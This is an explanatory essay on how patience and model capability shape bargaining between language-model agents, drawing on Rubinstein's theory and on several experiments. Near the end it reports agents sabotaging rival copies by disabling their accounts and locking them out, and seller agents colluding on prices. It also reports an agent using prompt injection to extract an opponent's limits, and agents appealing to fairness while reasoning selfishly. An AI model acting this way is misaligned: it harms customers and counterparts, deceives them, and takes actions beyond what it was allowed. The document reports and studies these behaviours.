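Rubinstein's formula predicts that the more patient side gets the larger share if each side knows how patient the other is. A researcher can meet this condition with language-model agents by writing both discount factors into both agents' instructions. The prediction is harder to test on people because they bring their own patience to an experiment.

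### Patience when people bargain

In *An Experimental Study of Sequential Bargaining* (Ochs and Roth, 1989), people took turns making offers, and later deals were worth less. *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) reuses one version of the game, which lasts up to three rounds. The players divide 100 points, with discount factors of 0.6 for the first proposer and 0.4 for the other player. If both care only about points, the first proposer should get 84 and the other player 16. Swapping the discount factors should cut the first proposer's share to 64.

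Ochs and Roth found that such predictions had little value. First proposers had an advantage, but its size didn't match the theory, and the pattern of refusals and counter-offers showed that players cared about more than money. *Discounting in finite time bargaining experiments* (Heggedal and McKay, 2024) reports that an even split was the most common result in classic experiments of this kind, whatever the discount factors.

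Kim, Lim and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2024), in *Patience Is Power*, tested patience with real delays and found a small effect. Each refusal postponed a player's payment by a week or a month. Players with the shorter delay did better, but by less than 3.5% of the total. About half of all first proposals were even splits.

*Sequential Bargaining in the Field* (Backus, Blake and colleagues, 2018) studied haggling on eBay and counted buyers as patient if they later chose the slowest shipping. For used goods, these buyers paid 7.2 percentage points less, measured against the item's average fixed price. The gap was 5.7 points after adjusting for both sides' bargaining experience, and there was no significant effect for new goods. Buyers who choose slow shipping may also be thriftier in other ways, so patience may not be the whole cause. Shipping choice explained only about 0.05% of the variation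 in used-goods prices, so it is almost useless for predicting the price of a single deal, even though the average prices differed.

### Setting patience by wording

In *LLMs at the Bargaining Table* (2024), an early test with language models, Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues had two copies of Gemini 1.0 Ultra haggle over the price of an item. Some prompts called the agent patient, while others called it busy and told it to settle fast, even at a slightly worse price. No prompt gave a discount factor, so Deng and colleagues used Rubinstein's formula to work out which discount factors would explain the agreed prices.

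When both agents knew each other's limits, the results resembled the theory's predictions. The impatient wording changed prices and lowered the inferred discount factors. The seller, which always made the first offer, had an advantage. Its share of the surplus stayed roughly constant when its cost changed, as the formula predicts for fixed discount factors.

These results don't show that the agents reasoned about delay. The impatient prompt told the seller to accept less, so a lower price may only mean that it followed instructions. Agents that always split the surplus the same way would also produce a constant share. Deng and colleagues used the formula to infer the discount factors, so those values can't be evidence for it. The researchers describe their findings as a proof of concept.

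### Nine models with known discount factors

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) gave agents explicit discount factors. In their game, a seller makes a product for $30 per unit, and a buyer resells it for $60. They negotiate a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knows whether demand will be high, averaging 80 units, or low, averaging 40. The seller thinks both are equally likely. The best possible deal creates a surplus of about $2,160 if demand is high and $960 if it is low.

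Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models, three each from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In the main experiment of 2,160 negotiations, each model bargained with a copy of itself. The agents alternated offers and messages for up to ten rounds, and got nothing if they didn't agree. Each agent's prompt listed both agents' discount factors and gave the formula for reducing the value of a later deal.

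The table compares the buyer's average share of the surplus with the equilibrium that Liang and Xu calculated for this game. The shares don't include the loss from delay.

| Buyer's discount factor | Seller's discount factor | Buyer's share in theory | Buyer's actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 51.3% | 51.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 25.0% | 51.3% |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 13.1% | 40.2% |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 91.4% | 70.9% |

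Large differences in patience moved the split in the direction theory predicts, but by less. Compared with equal patience, the buyer's share fell by 11 percentage points when the buyer was very impatient (theory predicts 38) and rose by 19 points when the seller was very impatient (theory predicts 40).

Moderately lowering the buyer's discount factor, from 0.9 to 0.7, should have halved its share, but its average share barely moved. Agents like A and B, who discount at 1% and 4% per day, differ much less. With one round per day, their discount factors would be 0.99 and 0.96. The theory still gives A 80 of the 100 hours, but these results give little reason to expect language models to produce that split.

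Proposing first hardly helped either. Buyers got 54.1% when they made the first offer and 52.8% when the seller did, a gap of 1.3 points, while theory predicts about 4. The effect was this small even though the agents were told in their prompts that the proposer gets the larger share.

Impatient buyers that got a larger share than the theory predicts weren't always better off, because delay reduced the share's value. With a discount factor of 0.4, 40% of the surplus in the second round is worth 16% in the first, slightly more than the theory's 13%, but 40% in the third round is worth only about 6%. Talks with such a buyer lasted 2.6 rounds on average, so some buyers would have done better to accept a much smaller share immediately.

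Delay generally reduced the surplus the agents kept. They reached a deal in 98.9% of negotiations and captured 95.4% of the possible surplus before discounting. But they took about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in theory, and after discounting they kept only 66.2%.

### What patience explains

In Liang and Xu's experiment, patience explained 13.8% of the variation in the buyer's share. They report this as 90% of the *explained* variation, because the four features in their statistical model (the discount factors, the buyer's demand, who proposed first and the language model's capability tier) together explained only 15.4%.

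The other 85% came from everything the calculation left out, including chance differences between runs with identical instructions. Knowing both discount factors would reduce the typical error in predicting a single split by only about 7%. A firm whose agents make thousands of deals could still gain a lot from a change of 10 or 20 points in its average share.

The 90% figure doesn't show that patience matters more than the choice of model, because the calculation also left out which company had developed the model. The average shares and overall spread that Liang and Xu report imply that the choice of model accounted for about 20% of the variation across all completed deals, and patience for about 10%. (The figure for patience is lower than 13.8% because it includes deals in which one side lost money.) One unusual model, Qwen3-Max, produced most of the variation between models.

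### Differences between model families

The next table shows the buyer's average share when each model bargained with a copy of itself.

| Developer | Strongest model | Middle model | Weakest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2: 38% | GPT-5-mini: 42% | GPT-4o-mini: 40% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro: 54% | Gemini 3 Flash: 51% | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 44% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Max: 91% | Qwen3-32B: 67% | Qwen2.5-14B: 53% |

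When a model bargains with itself, a high share for the buyer could mean that the model buys well or sells badly. To separate the two, Liang and Xu had the strongest models from each company bargain with each other. Gemini 3 Pro got 67% of the surplus as a buyer and 48% as a seller, and GPT-5.2 got 55% and 43%. Qwen3-Max got 60% as a buyer but only 27% as a seller, so the 91% buyer's share when it played itself was due in large part to weak selling.

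Within OpenAI's family, the more capable model did better in both roles. Against GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 got 52% as a buyer and 65% as a seller. But capability affected the quality of deals more consistently than how they were divided. With the weakest models, one side lost money in 19.2% of deals, compared with 0.6% for the middle models and none for the strongest. Among the three weakest, GPT-4o-mini made such a deal 36% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only one that can reason before answering, did so 3% of the time.

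Patience still mattered when models from different companies bargained with each other. Buyers received an average share of 81% when their discount factor was 0.9 and the seller's was 0.4, and 46% when the two values were reversed. By comparison, swapping the buyer and seller models changed the buyer's share by 7 to 18 percentage points.

The model families differed in how strongly they responded to patience. The table shows the buyer's share when each model bargained with itself and the seller's discount factor was 0.9.

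| Developer | Buyer's discount factor 0.9 | Buyer's discount factor 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 32% | 23% |
| Google | 51% | 29% |
| Alibaba | 70% | 68% |

OpenAI's and Google's models gave very impatient buyers about twice the theoretical share, while Alibaba's gave them five times the theoretical share and barely responded to their impatience. The overall average of 40% for these buyers therefore doesn't describe any model family well.

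The models also bargained differently. Gemini 3 Pro explicitly discussed the difference in patience in its private reasoning. As a buyer facing other companies' models, it conceded $7.60 per unit when it was the impatient side and $2.10 when the seller was impatient. Qwen3-Max conceded between $5.50 and $6.70 regardless of the discount factors.

### Bargaining without discount factors

Liang and Xu also ran 540 negotiations in which they removed every mention of patience and discounting. If neither side loses anything by waiting, the alternating-offers theory allows any split. The agents averaged 4.0 rounds, up from 3.4 when both discount factors were 0.9. But they captured about the same surplus, and the model families ranked in the same order. Buyers got 40% with OpenAI's models, 49% with Google's and 73% with Alibaba's. Something other than how each family handles discounting must therefore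 cause these differences.

Other changes affected the families' typical splits more. When agents could exchange only numbers, GPT-4o-mini's average share as a buyer rose from 40% to 64%, and GPT-5-mini's from 42% to 51%. Liang and Xu say that the family patterns survived this change, but in their figures OpenAI's buyers now averaged 52% and Google's 46%, which reverses the order. Only the high share for Alibaba's buyers clearly persisted.

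The effect of patience was steadier in another test, which doubled the resale price to $120 and used only OpenAI's models. Patient buyers facing impatient sellers got 76%, up from 63% at the original price, and impatient buyers facing patient sellers got 37%, up from 23%. Buyers as a group gained about 13 points, but the gap between the two pairings stayed at about 40 points.

### When a principal misstates its patience

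In delegation theory, a principal can gain by sending an agent more patient than itself, if the other side knows this and believes it will last. Liang and Xu tested a version of this idea by separating an agent's prompted patience from its principal's real patience. They set one agent's prompted discount factor to 0.9, 0.7 or 0.4 and kept its opponent's at 0.9. They then calculated what the resulting deals would be worth to a principal whose real discount factor was 0.9 or 0.7.

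The table shows how many of the nine models earned their principal the most, on average, with each kind of prompt.

| Principal's real discount factor | Role | Accurate patience | Overstated patience | Understated patience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Buyer | 4 | Not tested | 5 |
| 0.9 | Seller | 9 | Not tested | 0 |
| 0.7 | Buyer | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.7 | Seller | 2 | 7 | 0 |

For a principal with a real discount factor of 0.7, overstating patience worked best for seven models when they were sellers but for only three when they were buyers. GPT-5.2 did best with overstated patience as a buyer and accurate patience as a seller. Gemini 3 Pro did best with understated patience as a buyer and overstated patience as a seller.

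Telling an agent to be more patient than its principal can backfire, because a larger share may be worth less to the principal if it comes later. Suppose an agent prompted with a discount factor of 0.9 wins 50% of the surplus in the third round, while one prompted with 0.7 would have won 45% in the second. If the principal's real discount factor is 0.7, the first deal is worth 24.5% of the surplus today and the second 31.5%.

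Understating patience helped some buyers for a related reason. On average, prompting a buyer with a patience of 0.7 instead of 0.9 didn't reduce its share, but shortened the talks from 3.4 rounds to 3.1. Theory predicts that such a buyer would lose much more from a smaller share than it gained from finishing sooner.

When the principal's real discount factor was 0.9, GPT-4o-mini gained the most from a prompt that understated it, earning $278 more as a buyer when the prompt said 0.7. The lower number may have helped more by reducing arithmetic mistakes than by making the agent less patient. When two copies of GPT-4o-mini bargained with each other at a discount factor of 0.9, more than half of their deals lost money for one side, so a prompt that only reduced mistakes would also have raised profits.

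Averaged over all models and conditions, choosing the best prompt instead of the accurate one gained $18 to $75 per deal, or 1% to 5% of the average surplus, depending on the role and the real discount factor. These figures are probably too high, because Liang and Xu used the same negotiations to choose the best prompt and to measure its advantage. With only 15 runs per setting, some prompts would look best by luck. Their statistical tests show that prompted patience affected payoffs, but a firm would need new negotiations to confirm which setting suits its model.

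### Strategy, obedience or a taste for even splits

The agents may have worked out that an impatient opponent has more to lose from a refusal. Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning and its changing concessions fit this explanation. Agents also settled sooner when the buyer was very impatient, and the strongest models took more advantage of an impatient seller than the weakest did.

But agents that fully understood the game would have responded to a drop from 0.9 to 0.7. The agents tested also got a subtler implication of patience wrong. A buyer with high demand can pretend that demand is low to get better terms, and theory predicts that impatient buyers will do this more. Liang and Xu had another AI model classify the buyers' messages and reasoning, and it found high-demand buyers posing as low-demand ones in 17.8% of their turns when both sides were patient, but in only 9.2% when the buyer was very impatient.

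The agents may instead have reacted to the word "patience", which the prompts used for the discount factors. A model could have learned from its training data that patient negotiators do better, and bargained harder or more softly without calculating anything. An agent following such a rule of thumb could easily miss the difference between 0.9 and 0.7. Still, the agents didn't respond to every cue. The statement that proposers get more had little visible effect, though that cue was weaker because the two sides took turns proposing.

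Keeping the discounting formula but giving the discount factors a neutral name would help separate calculation from obedience. So would making both agents very impatient, which Liang and Xu never did. With both discount factors at 0.4 and demand known, theory predicts that the first proposer would get 71% of the surplus. An agent that only compared the two levels of patience would have no basis for departing from an even split.

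A tendency towards even splits could explain why the average results were less extreme than predicted. People show the same tendency, and language models learn from what people write. Backus and colleagues found that sellers and buyers on eBay often proposed the midpoint between their last offers, and that the other side was especially likely to accept it.

However, a preference for equality can't explain why Alibaba's models gave very impatient buyers 68%, or why Qwen3-Max gave buyers 91% overall. The agents' talk of fairness also seems to have been partly tactical. According to the AI classifier, in 56.5% of turns an agent appealed to fairness in its message while its private reasoning was purely self-interested. Liang and Xu treat these classifications as exploratory because they didn't check them against human judgements.

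No single explanation fits all nine models. The results are most consistent with models that respond only partially to large differences in patience and have different bargaining habits. The evidence of strategic reasoning is strongest for Gemini 3 Pro and almost absent for Qwen3-Max.

### Conditions that remain untested

Liang and Xu set both agents' outside options to zero, so their results can't show whether an impatient agent would use a good alternative to protect its share, or whether a patient one would recognise when its opponent could credibly threaten to leave.

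Both agents also received the correct discount factors for the whole negotiation, so neither had to infer, prove or doubt the other's patience. In practice, a firm may hide its urgency, and an agent that responds to a discount factor in its instructions might not infer patience from an opponent's slow replies or repeated refusals.

The delays were also artificial, since a round took only seconds and waiting lowered payoffs only through the payoff formula. The models came from three companies and are older than the strongest models now available. Liang and Xu list Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama and xAI's Grok among the models that future work should cover.

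Finally, only one principal at a time chose its agent's patience, while the opponent's stayed fixed at 0.9. Liang and Xu leave for future work the case in which both principals choose at once.

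## Does the more capable model win whatever its position?

Most of the differences in how Liang and Xu's model families bargained persisted even without discounting, so an agent's share depends partly on which model it runs on. If more capable models bargain better, a principal could make up for a weak position by paying for a stronger model. But the formulas for dividing A and B's 100 hours include only discount factors, fallbacks and outside options, not skill.

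### Why the formulas leave out skill

Nash assumed that bargainers were equally skilled. In Rubinstein's model, extra skill doesn't help against a competent opponent. If both discount factors are 0.9, B's equilibrium strategy is to accept any offer of at least 47.4 hours and to demand 52.6 whenever it proposes. If B sticks to this, A can't get more than 52.6 hours, however capable A is. B doesn't need to work out the strategy itself, because its principal could write the two numbers into its instructions.

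The weighted Nash solution has a parameter, α, that could represent skill, but only if some test outside the negotiation set its value in advance.

### Where skill could matter

Being able to work out the other side's position becomes valuable when positions are secret. Suppose A has a discount factor of 0.9 and thinks there is a 40% chance that B's is 0.7 and a 60% chance that it is 0.9. A's best offer is one that either type of B would accept, which leaves A with 53 hours. If A could tell which type it faced, and B knew that A could tell, A would average 64 hours.

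Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, built a program with a simple model of its opponent. It chooses the offer with the highest expected gain, and after each reply it discards the opponent valuations that the reply rules out. Suppose it is selling an item worth 20 cents to it, and the buyer's valuation could be anywhere from 10 cents to $1. It asks 60 cents, which the buyer has a 44% chance of accepting. If the buyer refuses, the program rules out valuations of 60 cents or more and asks 40 cents. It assumes that a buyer takes any profitable offer, so a buyer that foresaw the price cut could exploit the program by waiting.

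More capable models may also be harder to deceive. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), an agent had to choose routes using overlapping reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. Nobody warned the agent. As the lies became more frequent, Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 85% accuracy, while the smaller Sonnet models fell to 62%. Lies may be harder to detect in a two-party negotiation, because the agent has no honest sources to compare with its opponent's claims.

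Skill could also mean knowing what opening demand to make. Suppose B tends to settle halfway between the opening positions. If B first offers A 40 hours, A gets 55 by opening at 70 and 65 by opening at 90. An extreme first demand gains A nothing if B already knows what it should accept.

Some apparent negotiating skill is just the absence of mistakes. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone but whose agent bought one for $900, a mistake that even an unskilled seller could profit from.

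A capable agent might also hold out longer, for example by keeping track of a long negotiation and timing the last offer. But better models usually cost more per token, which could weaken the agent's position. When offers come quickly and agents subtract token costs from their gains, the agent with the cheaper model can take almost the whole surplus.

### Two markets run by Claude agents

In December 2025, Anthropic gave 69 employees $100 each and had AI agents buy and sell their belongings (*Project Deal*, 2026). Claude first interviewed each employee about what they wanted to sell, what they would pay and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. The agents then traded in the company's messaging system without consulting anyone. In the one market whose deals the employees carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

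Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. The table shows the estimated difference when a person had Opus instead of Haiku.

| Outcome | Difference with Opus |
|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.1 more |
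| Chance of selling a listed item | 7 points higher (not statistically significant) |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower |

The average item sold for about $20, so each price difference was about an eighth of the average price. These comparisons come close to isolating the effect of the model. Each person brought the same belongings, price limits and instructions to every market, so their fallbacks and any loss from delay were the same with either model.

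But some of the advantage may come from finding better trading partners rather than from better haggling. An Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and several buyers bid it up to $65. A Haiku agent asked $40 for the same ruby and sold it for $35. Bargaining theory predicts that a second serious buyer raises the price, so Opus may have created a stronger position for itself rather than overcome a weak one.

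A better bargaining position can matter more than a better model. A seller keeps the item until there is a deal, so under Nash's solution each extra dollar the item is worth to the seller raises the price by 50 cents. Opus's $2.68 advantage is therefore equivalent to the seller valuing the item about $5.40 more. By this measure, a seller who used Haiku but valued the item $10 more would get a higher price than one who used Opus. In Liang and Xu's experiments, reversing a large difference in patience between the strongest models changed the split more than swapping the models did.

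Anthropic also checked whether telling an agent to bargain hard helped. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less, and aggressive sellers weren't significantly more likely to sell. The aggressive sellers' items sold for about $6 more, but these sellers had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After adjusting for this, Anthropic found no significant effect and concluded that the model mattered much more than the instructions. But asking a high price is a way to bargain hard, so the adjustment may have removed part of the effect. Employees also chose their own instructions, while Anthropic assigned the models at random.

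Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) was a more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, told Claude about their tastes in a short chat, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would like. Each also ranked ten books so that Anthropic could score the results. Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model again made more difference to negotiating outcomes than the instructions did. Differences in the participants' positions can't explain this, because the reruns kept the original books and preferences. Agents told to be tough and ruthless still did slightly better, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026).

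Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), in *Agentic Interactions*, found a larger role for instructions. They had people write instructions for buyer and seller agents. Who designed an agent mattered as much as, and often more than, shared information or code. The results varied at least as much as when people negotiated for themselves.

These findings are compatible because the relative importance of models and instructions depends on how much each varies. Opus and Haiku differ greatly in capability, whereas two short interviews may lead to similar instructions. If every firm in a market used the same model, no firm would gain an advantage from its model, and instructions would matter more.

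### A tournament of prompts

Michelle Vaccaro, Jared Curhan and colleagues held a tournament in which people from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents. Warmer agents did better across more than 180,000 negotiations, though MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* reports that many entrants had expected a ruthless agent to do best. Aggressive agents sometimes got strong terms when they reached a deal, but they caused more talks to fail.

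A warm agent can do better overall than a cold one, even if it gets less from each deal, by reaching deals more often. Suppose a cold agent gets 60% of the surplus when it reaches a deal, but does so only 70% of the time. It averages 42%. A warm agent that gets 48% and reaches a deal 95% of the time averages about 46%.

MIT Sloan describes a round robin in which the agents negotiated scenarios ranging from simple sales to contracts with several issues. Entrants faced a common set of opponents, so an easy draw can't explain the advantage of warmth. The two sides of a scenario may not have been equally strong, though, so a gap between a particular buyer and seller could still reflect their positions. Entrants also chose their agents' manner, and people who write good prompts may prefer warm agents for other reasons.

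Some agents used tactics that would make little sense against people. 凤凰网 reports that one agent tried to extract private information through *prompt injection*, which means hiding instructions in a message to make an opponent act against the opponent's own principal. An attacker that learned its opponent's limit this way could make a final offer just inside it. Resistance to such attacks may therefore be as valuable as skill at haggling.

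### Differences between mismatched models

Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) reports that in December 2026 Yale promoted an analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models. The article names neither the models nor the winner, but it very probably describes Bergemann and colleagues' study of bargaining with private information, because Bergemann works at Yale and the numbers match.

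In that study, every pairing bargained over the same items, so the models faced the same costs and values in each role. Differences between models in the same role therefore don't come from their positions. But o3's high opening prices and Gemini 2.5 Flash's quick concessions could reflect either skill or habit.

The loss from using a weaker model may also depend on whether the agent is buying or selling. In retail negotiations, buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more than when both agents were equally capable, Stanford HAI reports. Weak sellers seem to lose more. Strong buyers won price cuts 5% to 11% larger from weak sellers than from strong ones, according to *Is agentic AI good at the art of the deal*, a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin.

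A high score on a negotiation test does not always mean a large share. The blog post *LLMs better sellers than buyers* describes a Berkeley test in which Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest overall score, settled fastest and closed every deal, but an agent can close every deal quickly by conceding too much.

### Skill or a trained manner

Developers train language models to be helpful and considerate, and a model may treat an opponent the way it treats a user. Anthropic recounts that employees goaded an earlier Claude model that ran a shop into selling goods at a substantial loss. A model's share of a bargain may therefore depend on how accommodating its training made it, as well as on its ability to plan.

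Qian and colleagues tested whether different kinds of bargainers behave differently in identical positions. Three players each started with ten chips of every colour. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player privately valued each of the other colours at between 10 cents and $1. If blue chips were worth 20 cents to one player and 90 cents to another, the two could share a gain of 70 cents per blue chip traded. Each player made three proposals.

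The researchers ran the game with 216 people, then repeated the same starting conditions with language models and with their Bayesian program. People proposed trades that looked fair. GPT-4o gave away more of the gain, and other copies of GPT-4o usually accepted its offers. The Bayesian program made self-interested offers that its opponents often refused, yet its groups captured 74% to 80% of the largest possible gain. In the version with three colours, the best language-model groups captured 62% and people captured 59%.

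Similar totals can result from very different ways of bargaining. The experiment doesn't show who would win in a mixed group, because each kind of player bargained only with its own kind. The language models date from 2024, so newer ones may be less generous.

Training can also change an agent's share without making the model larger, as it did for the small Qwen3 seller that Bergemann and colleagues trained. A high share is therefore not a reliable sign of general capability.

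Bargaining theory can describe a considerate agent by changing its objective. Suppose A's training makes it value each of B's hours a fifth as much as its own, while B values only its own hours. If both fallbacks are 0, Nash's solution maximises

(x + 0.2y) · y,

where x is A's hours, y is B's, and x + y = 100. A gets 37.5 hours and B gets 62.5. If A valued B's hours half as much as its own, it would give B all 100. In effect, A has merged part of B's objective into its own without getting anything in return. If both agents were equally considerate, they would split the hours evenly again.

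Being eager to agree works like having a lower fallback. If A treats a failed negotiation as a loss equivalent to 20 hours, it gets 40 hours instead of 50. It may also accept deals that leave its principal worse off than no deal would.

Such assumptions could explain almost any low share after the fact, so researchers need separate tests for them. They could let A choose the split alone and not let B refuse. If A gave hours away, it would be considerate and not just a poor negotiator. They could also offer A a final deal slightly worse than its fallback. Only an agent that was eager to agree, or had made a mistake, would accept. To test for skill, they could change A's position or opponent and see whether A adjusted its offers sensibly.

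### How developers want agents to treat the other side

In *Project Deal*, Anthropic noted that no policy or legal frameworks yet existed for AI models that trade on people's behalf. In October 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic was asking law firms how lawyers pursue a client's interests while keeping the result fair. Colliander (2026), in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, asks how a machine can be loyal to its client without disregarding the other side's interests.

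凤凰网 reports that, according to the newspaper's sources, Anthropic was working on norms for negotiations between models. The sources said the company was considering how often an agent should consult its user, and how sceptical it should be of its opponent without becoming paranoid. They said it had also explored having users sign a document confirming the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Anthropic declined to comment.

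Rules like these would affect an agent's bargaining power as well as its manners. Under Schelling's theory, needing permission to pay more than $500 would count as a commitment because the agent can't go higher on its own, although waiting for the user could delay the deal. A signed document might help the agent prove that its limits are real, but it could also reveal how much more the user would pay.

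A developer might prefer agents that settle easily, even if each customer would like a tougher one. If the developer's model represents both the buyer and the seller in a deal, tougher bargaining by one only moves money between two customers, while a failed deal hurts both.

### Whose objective the agent serves

An agent's generosity goes against its user's objective only if the user wouldn't have chosen it. In *Project Swap*, some cooperative agents knowingly accepted books that their users had ranked lower, so that every agent could get one. If a user wanted only the best book, the agent gave up some of what that user wanted. But the experiment was meant to get everyone a book they would enjoy, and many users might have approved of helping colleagues. One employee in *Project Deal* asked for an agent that would seem nice and not haggle.

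Apparent generosity can also be self-interest. In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, Anthropic had three to eight agents compete to sell the same product, each instructed to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched one another's public prices to the penny. This cooperation served the agents' own objectives at the customers' expense.

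An agent can also bargain well for the wrong thing. In *Project Swap*, agents were right 61% of the time about which of two books their user would prefer, compared with 50% for random guessing. Anthropic found that the market fell short mainly because agents lacked information about their users, not because they traded badly. In *Project Deal*, one agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one the user already owned, a mistake that a better price would not have fixed.

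### Would a trained manner survive competition?

If accommodating agents get worse prices, users might switch to tougher ones, but only if they notice the difference. In *Project Deal*, 28 people had Haiku in one of the mixed markets and Opus in the other. When they ranked the results without knowing which model was which, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also rated the two models' deals as equally fair. A firm that compares prices across thousands of deals could detect a gap that an individual would miss.

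Tough bargaining also gains an agent less as more agents adopt it. In Nash's demand game, if agents can demand either 40 or 60 hours, an agent that demands 60 averages 54 hours when a tenth of its opponents also demand 60. When a third of them do, it averages 40, the same as an agent that demands 40. If principals kept switching to whichever type got more hours, about a third of agents would end up demanding 60.

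This might explain why ruthless instructions helped slightly in *Project Swap*, where some opponents were cooperative, but cold agents did badly in the MIT tournament, where many entrants had chosen ruthless strategies. The two experiments differed in many other ways that could also explain the results.

More capable models won't necessarily become more ruthless or more considerate. In another experiment from *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, three copies of the same Claude model each had to rewrite the same program in a different language, at first without knowing about the others. Copies of every model tested began sabotaging their rivals' work, for example by disabling their accounts. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model. Most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.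 In many of these truces, the agents apologised and asked a human to decide.

But the more capable Mythos models often locked their rivals out before agreeing to a truce. Anthropic therefore treats cooperation as separate from other capabilities, and warns that more capable models can also use force more quickly. If an agent's opponent can take control of the shared machines before anyone makes an offer, a strong position under the bargaining rules may not protect the agent.
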